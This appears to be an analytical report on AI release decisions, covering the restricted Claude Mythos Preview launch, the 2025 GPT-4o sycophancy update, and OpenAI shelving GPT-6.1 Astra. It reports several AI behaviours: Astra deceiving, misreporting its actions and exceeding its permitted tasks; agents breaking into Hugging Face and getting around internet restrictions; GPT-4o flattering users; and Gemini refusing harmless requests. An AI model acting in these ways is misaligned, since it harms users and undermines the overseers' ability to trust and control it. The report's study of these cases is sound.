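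A company that withholds its best model today can therefore expect several months before anyone can download an equivalent. AISI calls this period "preparation time" for the people who defend computer systems. It warns that its figures don't predict how quickly open models will match OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

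### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

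Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted the makers of important software to find and fix its flaws first. It gave access to the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 others that maintain critical software. It also wanted time to develop filters that would block the most dangerous requests.

The decision rule compares a full release with none, but a restricted release can be better than either. With the earlier numbers and no rivals, a full release has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15, a net loss of 5. Suppose that giving the model only to trusted defenders keeps 40% of the benefit and causes 10% of the harm. The net gain is then 4 minus 1.5, or 2.5, compared with zero for keeping the model internal. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted reasoning of this kind on the day of the announcement,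 in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

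Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, fixed flaws much more slowly. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in open-source software. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

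In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results are evidence against this, at least for the models available before April. His complaint about patches is stronger, although the count came early in the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a flaw, and it probably missed some that maintainers had fixed without an announcement.

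A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. In late October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use an open model to learn from fixes that a withheld model made possible. The delay has to last long enough for users to update their software, which some are slow to do.

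How soon a comparable model appeared after Anthropic's announcement depends on what counts as comparable. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. This did not necessarily make withholding Mythos futile, because OpenAI still controlled GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's safeguards worked, the model gave ordinary customers a substitute for Mythos without giving attackers one.

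Open-weight models took longer. If the gap Epoch measured in October holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in hacking around October or November 2026, or later if the April jump proves harder to copy. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months. It added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme was reaching very few of those it was meant to protect.

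People outside such a programme have to defend themselves with whatever they can get. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. An opponent quoted in the article replies that an extortion gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital.

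Anthropic ended its own restriction sooner than its statements had suggested. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5 (AWS, 2026; Nolan, 2026). The nine-week delay since April gave defenders a useful start. But researchers soon found a way around Fable's filters, so the delay had not been long enough for Anthropic to finish the safeguards it had said it needed.

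### Whether restraint can spread

Defenders of withholding also answer the futility argument by saying that one company's restraint may persuade others to follow. In that case, r depends partly on what the company does.

In the third row of the table, where release was the better choice, total harm is 15 and total benefit is 10 if the company releases its model, a net loss of 5. If it withholds the model and its rivals release theirs, the harm is 9 and the benefit is 2, a net loss of 7. If every company withholds, the loss is zero. Suppose that withholding has a probability q of persuading all the rivals to withhold too. The company's expected loss from withholding is then 7(1 − q), which is less than 5 when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. The company could therefore reasonably withhold its model even if its rivals would probably release theirs anyway.

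With the same numbers, the belief that withholding is futile can be self-fulfilling. If every company releases because it expects the others to, they all end up with the net loss of 5, although each would have preferred that nobody released.

Past restraint has had mixed effects. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, researchers at Brown University published a copy within months. According to Fox Business, Google's Meena team wanted at least a limited release like GPT-2's, so OpenAI's caution became a precedent for people who wanted to release more. Google's caution did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT. It also gave other companies little reason to show the same restraint, because a startup with no reputation to protect could accept all of Dean's arguments and still launch.

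Anthropic tried harder to start a norm when it restricted Mythos Preview. It invited other developers to help set industry standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, but this is weak evidence that the attempt failed, because developers had had little time to agree on a standard.

If other companies also withhold models, that doesn't show they are following another developer's example. They might be protecting trade secrets, obeying a government or holding back a model that doesn't work properly. OpenAI, for example, might have decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra whatever other developers were doing, since few customers would want a model that exceeded its authorisation.

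Better evidence would be a company holding back a working model that customers want, under a standard it had already agreed to, while a competitor was selling something similar. The evidence would be stronger if the company had freely released comparable models before, because holding this one back would then be a change in its behaviour. Researchers could also check whether the company kept to the standard after losing customers, which Google did not do with its own rules in early 2023.

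Any norm would also have to include the developers of open-weight models, since they determine how much time there is to prepare. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities does not cover them so far. If Z.ai finished a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and delayed publishing the weights for a few months while software makers fixed security flaws, that would be much stronger evidence of a norm than another restricted launch by Anthropic.

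## What developers' own risk assessments catch and miss

People who consider backlash a weak reason to withhold a model would have developers rely on their own risk assessments, so their advice is only as good as those assessments. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of one assessment that failed, for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

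### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model praise and agree with people far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

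The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models to give good answers. The model answers sample prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

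Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured their reactions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked how the model answered questions about suicide and health, but it had no test for sycophancy.

The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some of them said the update "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

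The trial was a poor check because it repeated the mistake in the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn a thumbs-up, then judged it partly by how often it earned one. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether he can stop paying rent until his landlord fixes the heating. A sycophantic chatbot tells him he can, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. He receives an eviction notice two months later, after the trial has ended.

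OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account on 2 May revealed the testers' doubts. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It would also announce small updates, explain their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this history, but a company inventing an excuse would be unlikely to say that its own staff had sensed the problem.

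### Earlier warnings

Ethicists had described part of the problem more than three years earlier. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, including Abeba Birhane and Iason Gabriel, listed 21 risks in six groups. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, so they were outsiders to OpenAI but not to the industry.

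One of the six groups of risks concerns conversation with human-like chatbots. Weidinger and colleagues argued that people tend to attribute human qualities to such chatbots, and may then rely on them too much or use them unsafely. People may also confide in a chatbot, which gives its operator a chance to exploit their trust. Elsewhere, Weidinger and colleagues discussed a prototype medical chatbot, built on GPT-3, that in a test told a pretend patient to commit suicide.

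DeepMind's 2021 paper "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" correctly predicted that people would confide in chatbots and trust them too much. It did not predict that a company would accidentally make a model flatter its users by training it on their approval. The paper's list of 21 risks is also a weak guide to what to test in the week before a launch, because almost any model failure could be matched to a risk on the list.

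Anthropic, a competitor, had published a more specific warning 18 months earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots and found that all of them tended to adjust their answers to suit the user. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which comes close to explaining why OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from its trial.

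OpenAI also knew about the issue. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and it had researchers working on emotional reliance. But OpenAI did not require a model to pass a check for either before launch. An ethicist who repeated Weidinger's warning in April 2025 would therefore have told OpenAI little it didn't know. This counts against the claim that critics always supply evidence the developer lacks. The case also shows that a company can know about a risk and still leave it out of the assessment it uses to make its decision.

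### Harm to vulnerable users

The faulty update lasted only a few days, but families, doctors and state governments have raised concerns about ChatGPT's effect on people in distress over a much longer period. The evidence ranges from controlled experiments to allegations that no court has tested.

Experiments show that sycophancy can change how people behave towards others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated these answers more highly and trusted the chatbot more. Because the researchers randomly assigned the type of answer, they can attribute these differences to sycophancy. However,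 being less willing to make up after a quarrel is far less serious than a mental health crisis.

The evidence on heavy use is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier or lonelier people may have used it more.

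In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With over 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can alter the figures considerably.

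These figures count people who appeared to be in trouble, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused it. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many such people would use a service this large even if it helped every one of them. But a fault in the chatbot that made things worse for only 1% of those 1.2 million people would harm 12,000 of them in a week.

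The gravest claims are in lawsuits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's sycophantic design reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed the product to market without enough testing. Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By August, the judge had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

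The youngest of the five was Adam Raine. His parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, while OpenAI denies causing his death and blames misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed. If his parents are right, the fault was already in a version that OpenAI thought good enough to keep.

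The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, have an unusually detailed record, and they allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine without a doctor's approval and dismissed her symptoms while she came off it. She died in February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint cites a low level of the medicine in her body. But IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* notes that these findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she is thought to have died, despite protests from users who had grown attached to it.

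Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. They accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states treat the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Weidinger and colleagues described these risks in 2021 but didn't allege that they were created on purpose. The states' allegation of intent also contradicts OpenAI's account of an accident. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) noted that the states had not yet proved their allegations in court.

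Another 41 lawsuits concern what OpenAI did after it found a danger. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account eight months earlier over violent conversations but had not told the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees had considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for doing so and has asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits.

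If the plaintiffs are right, this was a second case of OpenAI overruling staff who had noticed a problem. Outsiders may soon be able to decide for themselves. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered most of the conversations quoted in the lawsuits to go into the public record.

Judges have allowed some cases against chatbot companies to proceed without deciding whether the companies were at fault. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to dismiss a case over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, but he was deciding only whether it duplicated another lawsuit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a similar case against another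 company, Character Technologies, settled before the court reached the merits.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

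GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in other ways: it wrote better, handled complicated jobs by itself and gave up less easily. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and preventing "laziness" when a task gets difficult. Many customers might well have liked the model in a short trial, as they had liked the GPT-4o update, but this time OpenAI gave more weight to the tests that showed a problem.

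The outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the decision but did not think it showed that companies could be left to make such choices alone. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, said people need independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach these decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the halt a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

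Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intended to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for future versions and reward correct behaviour in further training. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this worked. In October OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and said it was better at staying within scope and admitting its limitations. But Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that the comparison was with an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so it is little evidence of how the new model would compare with GPT-6.1 Astra.

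Critics could not have found these faults, because no member of the public had used GPT-6.1 Astra, but they may still have influenced the decision indirectly. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and by September a US Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, though it says this was a separate matter. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The company so had strong reasons to look for unauthorised behaviour and to take any it found seriously.

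When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, no earlier failure had given it reason to test for sycophancy. It added a test only after the update went wrong, so its assessments have been better at catching kinds of failure that have already caused trouble than new ones.

### What a test can find before release

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra are relatively easy to test for. A company can give a model a task and a list of permitted actions, record everything it does, and compare the record with both the list and the model's own report of what it did. The company can repeat this thousands of times in a few days, without knowing anything about the user's life.

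A chatbot's effect on a troubled person is much harder to test. It may build up over months, and the person may enjoy the conversations that are harming them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. According to her parents' complaint, Wan sent or received 10,761 messages in September 2025, around 360 a day. OpenAI would learn very little about use like this from a test with a few dozen messages.

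| Harm | What a test can show before release | What it may miss | Who may notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding permissions or misreporting actions | How often the model does so in set tasks | Unfamiliar situations and groups of agents | The developer and business customers |
| Help with weapons or hacking | How often the model answers forbidden requests | New ways around the safeguards | The developer and outside testers with access |
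| Flattery | Whether the model endorses false or foolish claims | What users do as a result | Users, often within days |
| Dependence or a worsening crisis | How the model responds in simulated long conversations | Effects over months on a few vulnerable people | Families, doctors and charities |

Rare harms are difficult to find even when they appear quickly. A company might try a new model on 10,000 people and find that none of them comes to serious harm. By the statistical "rule of three", if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or 150,000 people among 500 million users. The trial therefore couldn't rule out a very serious problem, even if the company could recognise every case of harm, which it usually can't.

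Families and doctors can see what happens to someone after a conversation ends, so their reports deserve particular weight for the harms in the last row. But like the tenants' charity, they mostly see the cases that went wrong. The company has the conversations but doesn't know what happened to the people afterwards, so neither side can estimate the size of the problem well without the other's information.

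Critics also couldn't object to the GPT-4o update before its release, because OpenAI hadn't told anyone about it. Reports after the release could only help the company withdraw the update and design later tests. After the launch, Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

### Better assessment or deference

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that a missed harm is a reason to improve the assessment rather than defer to critics. The GPT-4o case largely supports them. OpenAI's testers had already warned it, and after the failure it added a test and gave their judgement more weight. It would also have been hard to choose which outsiders to follow, since some condemned GPT-4o as dangerous and others protested when OpenAI removed it.

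However, a company has to decide whether to release a model using the assessment it has, and a better one next year won't protect the people who use the model now. Until the company has a good test for a harm, passing the existing tests should do little to reassure it about that harm.

Suppose, as in the invented example used earlier, that a company gives its model a 10% chance of causing serious harm before hearing from critics. If the model then passes a test that would catch 90% of harmful models and never fails a harmless one, the chance falls to about 1%. If the test would catch only 10% of harmful models, passing it lowers the chance only to about 9%.

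Suppose critics then publish a reproducible failure, which was 12 times as common among harmful releases as among harmless ones. Their report raises the chance of serious harm to about 12% after the strong test and about 55% after the weak one. This assumes that critics are equally likely to find a failure whether or not the test would have caught it. The same report therefore deserves much more weight when the company's own tests are weak. A company that has tested thoroughly for unauthorised actions can reasonably be slower to change its mind about them than about the effects of a year of daily conversation, which it has hardly tested.

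The campaign group Common Sense Media made a report of this kind in October 2026, about the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI had introduced in August with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The group said that some of the protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI could repeat the group's checks within days. If it confirmed the faults, it would still have to decide whether to let teenagers keep using the chatbot while it repaired the protections.

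## How public pressure changes what companies do

Companies often change a product after people complain about it, but the change doesn't always improve the product. To find out whether the change helped, somebody has to measure the fault before and after the complaint. The best attempt at this concerns facial analysis software, not language models.

### The face-analysis audit

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The sellers were IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. *Gender Shades* tested each product on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were wrong about fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women. The audit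 named the companies, which had received their results before publication.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit in August 2018 to see whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. For comparison, it added Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar products but had not been in the first audit.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on all faces, 2017 | Error on all faces, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
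|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

Within seven months of the audit, all three named companies had released new versions, each of which reduced errors more for darker-skinned women than overall.

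Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison because nobody had tested them in 2017. If they had been improving as quickly as the named companies, the audit might have changed nothing. The named companies' average error on darker-skinned women fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in 2018, so the same improvement would mean starting from about 49% in 2017, which is about as bad as random guessing.

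The named companies therefore probably did improve faster, but it is less certain that the audit was the reason. IBM said in February 2018 that it had been working on a more accurate version for nine months, which would mean it started before it saw its results. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and software that does well on official portraits of politicians may do worse on blurred security camera images. IBM still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women, which is closer to Kairos's result than to Microsoft's.

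Amazon disputed its audit result, saying the researchers had tested an outdated version and a different feature from the one it sold for identifying people. It kept selling face recognition to the police until June 2020, when it announced a one-year moratorium during the protests over George Floyd's murder. IBM left the face recognition business the same week. Those protests were about how the police treat Black people. An audit of errors couldn't have settled whether the police should have the technology at all, because a more accurate system may be worse for the people they use it to follow.

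Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that they still struggled to understand the real-world impact of audits like theirs.

The study is a good guide to complaints like the one it tested. A gender label or an eviction deadline is either right or wrong, so critics can count the mistakes and count them again a year later. If the tenants' charity published the chatbot's error rate for people who write in imperfect English, the company would know exactly what it had to reduce. Most complaints about chatbots are harder to measure, and companies have responded to them less predictably.

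### Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok

| Case | What people demanded | What the company did | How quickly | Could outsiders check the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Accurate images of historical figures, and an end to refusals to show white people | Stopped Gemini from making any images of people | Within days | Yes, by typing the same request |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, August 2025 | The return of a model OpenAI had removed | Gave it back to paying users | Promised within about a day | Partly: they could see that users missed it, but not whether it was good for them |
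| xAI's Grok, January 2026 | An end to sexualised edits of real people's photographs | Limited the tool to subscribers, then blocked many such edits | About two weeks | Yes, by looking at public posts |

Three weeks after Google began letting its Gemini chatbot make images of people, users started posting the results. Asked for a German soldier from 1943, Gemini produced people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Much of the criticism came from the political right, and an opinion essay in Time describes those who spread the examples as "anti-woke X-users, including Elon Musk". Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February.

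Google agreed with the critics, whose politics had no bearing on whether they were right. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

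Earlier complaints had helped cause the fault. The Time essay suggests that Google was probably trying to avoid the stereotyped images of women and minorities that critics had condemned in older systems. Its response to those critics gave others a good reason to complain. A test that checked only for diversity in Gemini's pictures would have missed the fault, because the picture of the soldiers would have passed.

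Google took two days to turn off its feature for generating images of people and six months to bring it back, at first only for some paying customers. In the meantime, nobody could use it to draw a nurse or a footballer, although few people had complained about those images. A company can end a controversy quickly by removing a whole feature, but people who were using it without trouble lose it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value on the Monday after the pause, so it had a financial reason to end the controversy as well as a fault to fix.

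In August 2025, users pressed OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, a model that many critics considered harmful. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o, whose flattery had embarrassed the company that spring, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested that they had lost a companion or a writing partner, and some said GPT-5 felt cold. On 8 August, Sam Altman said paying users could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it was on their menus by default.

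The protesters had a reasonable complaint, since OpenAI had given them no notice. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

Users' strong attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show whether restoring it was good for them. They might have been attached because the model was unusually helpful or because it had made them dependent. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of the prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Users who objected to this change might have missed the very quality that Weidinger and colleagues had warned about. The people most harmed by flattery were also unlikely to campaign against it.

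OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, after two weeks' notice and despite another protest. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With 800 million weekly users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. By then, the lawsuits over GPT-4o had also given OpenAI a reason to remove it, so the second protest took place under different conditions from the first.

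The complaint about Grok was the most serious of the three. Grok is a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that answers requests on his social network X. In the last days of 2025, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and it often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

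Musk, who had been among the loudest critics of Gemini, said that Grok's critics wanted "any excuse for censorship". X's first restriction, on 9 January, limited the image tool to subscribers. The British government called this insulting because it turned an abusive service into a paid one. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Two days later X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users, including subscribers.

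This sequence suggests that regulators achieved something public criticism had not, though they acted within days of one another and X may already have been preparing the second restriction. Critics still contributed a great deal by collecting the examples that regulators responded to. Ofcom probably would not have acted so quickly on a complaint nobody could verify.

A restriction that a company announces may not fully work. After X's announcement, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another to Grok. It produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts, even though the reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. Public pressure had limited what strangers could see on X more than what Grok would produce in private. Finding this out required repeating the test, as Raji and Buolamwini had done with the face-analysis companies.

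### Whether criticism makes companies more secretive

Galactica's developers felt that critics had punished them for being open, and other companies may have drawn the same lesson. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the most systematic record of how open developers are. It scores each company on 100 questions, such as where the training data came from, who labelled it, and what the company knows about the people using its model.

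| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Searched for it themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Asked companies to submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Used companies' reports where they had them and searched for the rest |

Between the first two editions, the index seems to have worked rather like the audit of face-analysis software. The researchers publicly scored companies on specific questions, and the eight developers that appeared in both editions gained an average of 19 points. But much of the gain came from companies giving the researchers, on request, information they had not published before. The gains were also very uneven, with AI21 Labs going from 25 to 75 and OpenAI from 48 to 49.

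Part of the fall to 40 comes from changes to the index itself, so the fall is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it appears. For the 2025 edition, the researchers replaced many of the questions and made the standard harder to meet. They also scored a different group of companies, including some that had not submitted a report. In a hypothetical case where ten companies each score 58, adding three that each score 14 lowers the average to about 48, even though no company has become less open.

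Some companies disclosed less, however. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, the model family it released in April 2025. Its paper on the previous generation was over 90 pages long. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in any edition. Both companies had faced years of public criticism, so criticism alone can't explain why IBM disclosed more and Meta disclosed less.

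The timing also counts against blaming the Galactica affair for Meta becoming less open. Meta's papers on Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024 reported tests for bias, toxicity and false answers in considerable detail. We would have expected less detail if the reaction to Galactica in November 2022 had taught Meta to hide its models' flaws. Meta became less open much later, when it was under pressure from Chinese competitors and was defending itself in court over the books it had used as training data. A lawyer defending Meta in that case would advise against publishing a list of sources even if no ethicist had complained.

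Disputes over late reports give a little more information, because outsiders can see what happened after they complained. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. It published a short one about three weeks later, after criticism, and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety promises. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible, and xAI published a model card in August.

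In both cases the companies disclosed more after the criticism than before it. They might have been planning to publish all along, and a report that appears six weeks after launch is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the model on the first day. OpenAI declined to write a report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not advanced enough to need one. Critics disagreed. OpenAI kept to its position, but a month later it opened a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

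These disputes were about missing information. The argument that criticism makes companies more secretive concerns a different situation, in which critics use what a company has disclosed against it. A company that dropped a result after critics had quoted it would be good evidence for this argument. Suppose the tenants' chatbot came with a table of errors for polished and imperfect English, the charity put the table on a poster, and the next version's report omitted only that table. One such case could be a coincidence, but the same pattern at twenty companies would make the argument strong. The index can't show this pattern because it scores what a company discloses each year and doesn't record what happened to the company afterwards.

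### Anthropic in November 2026

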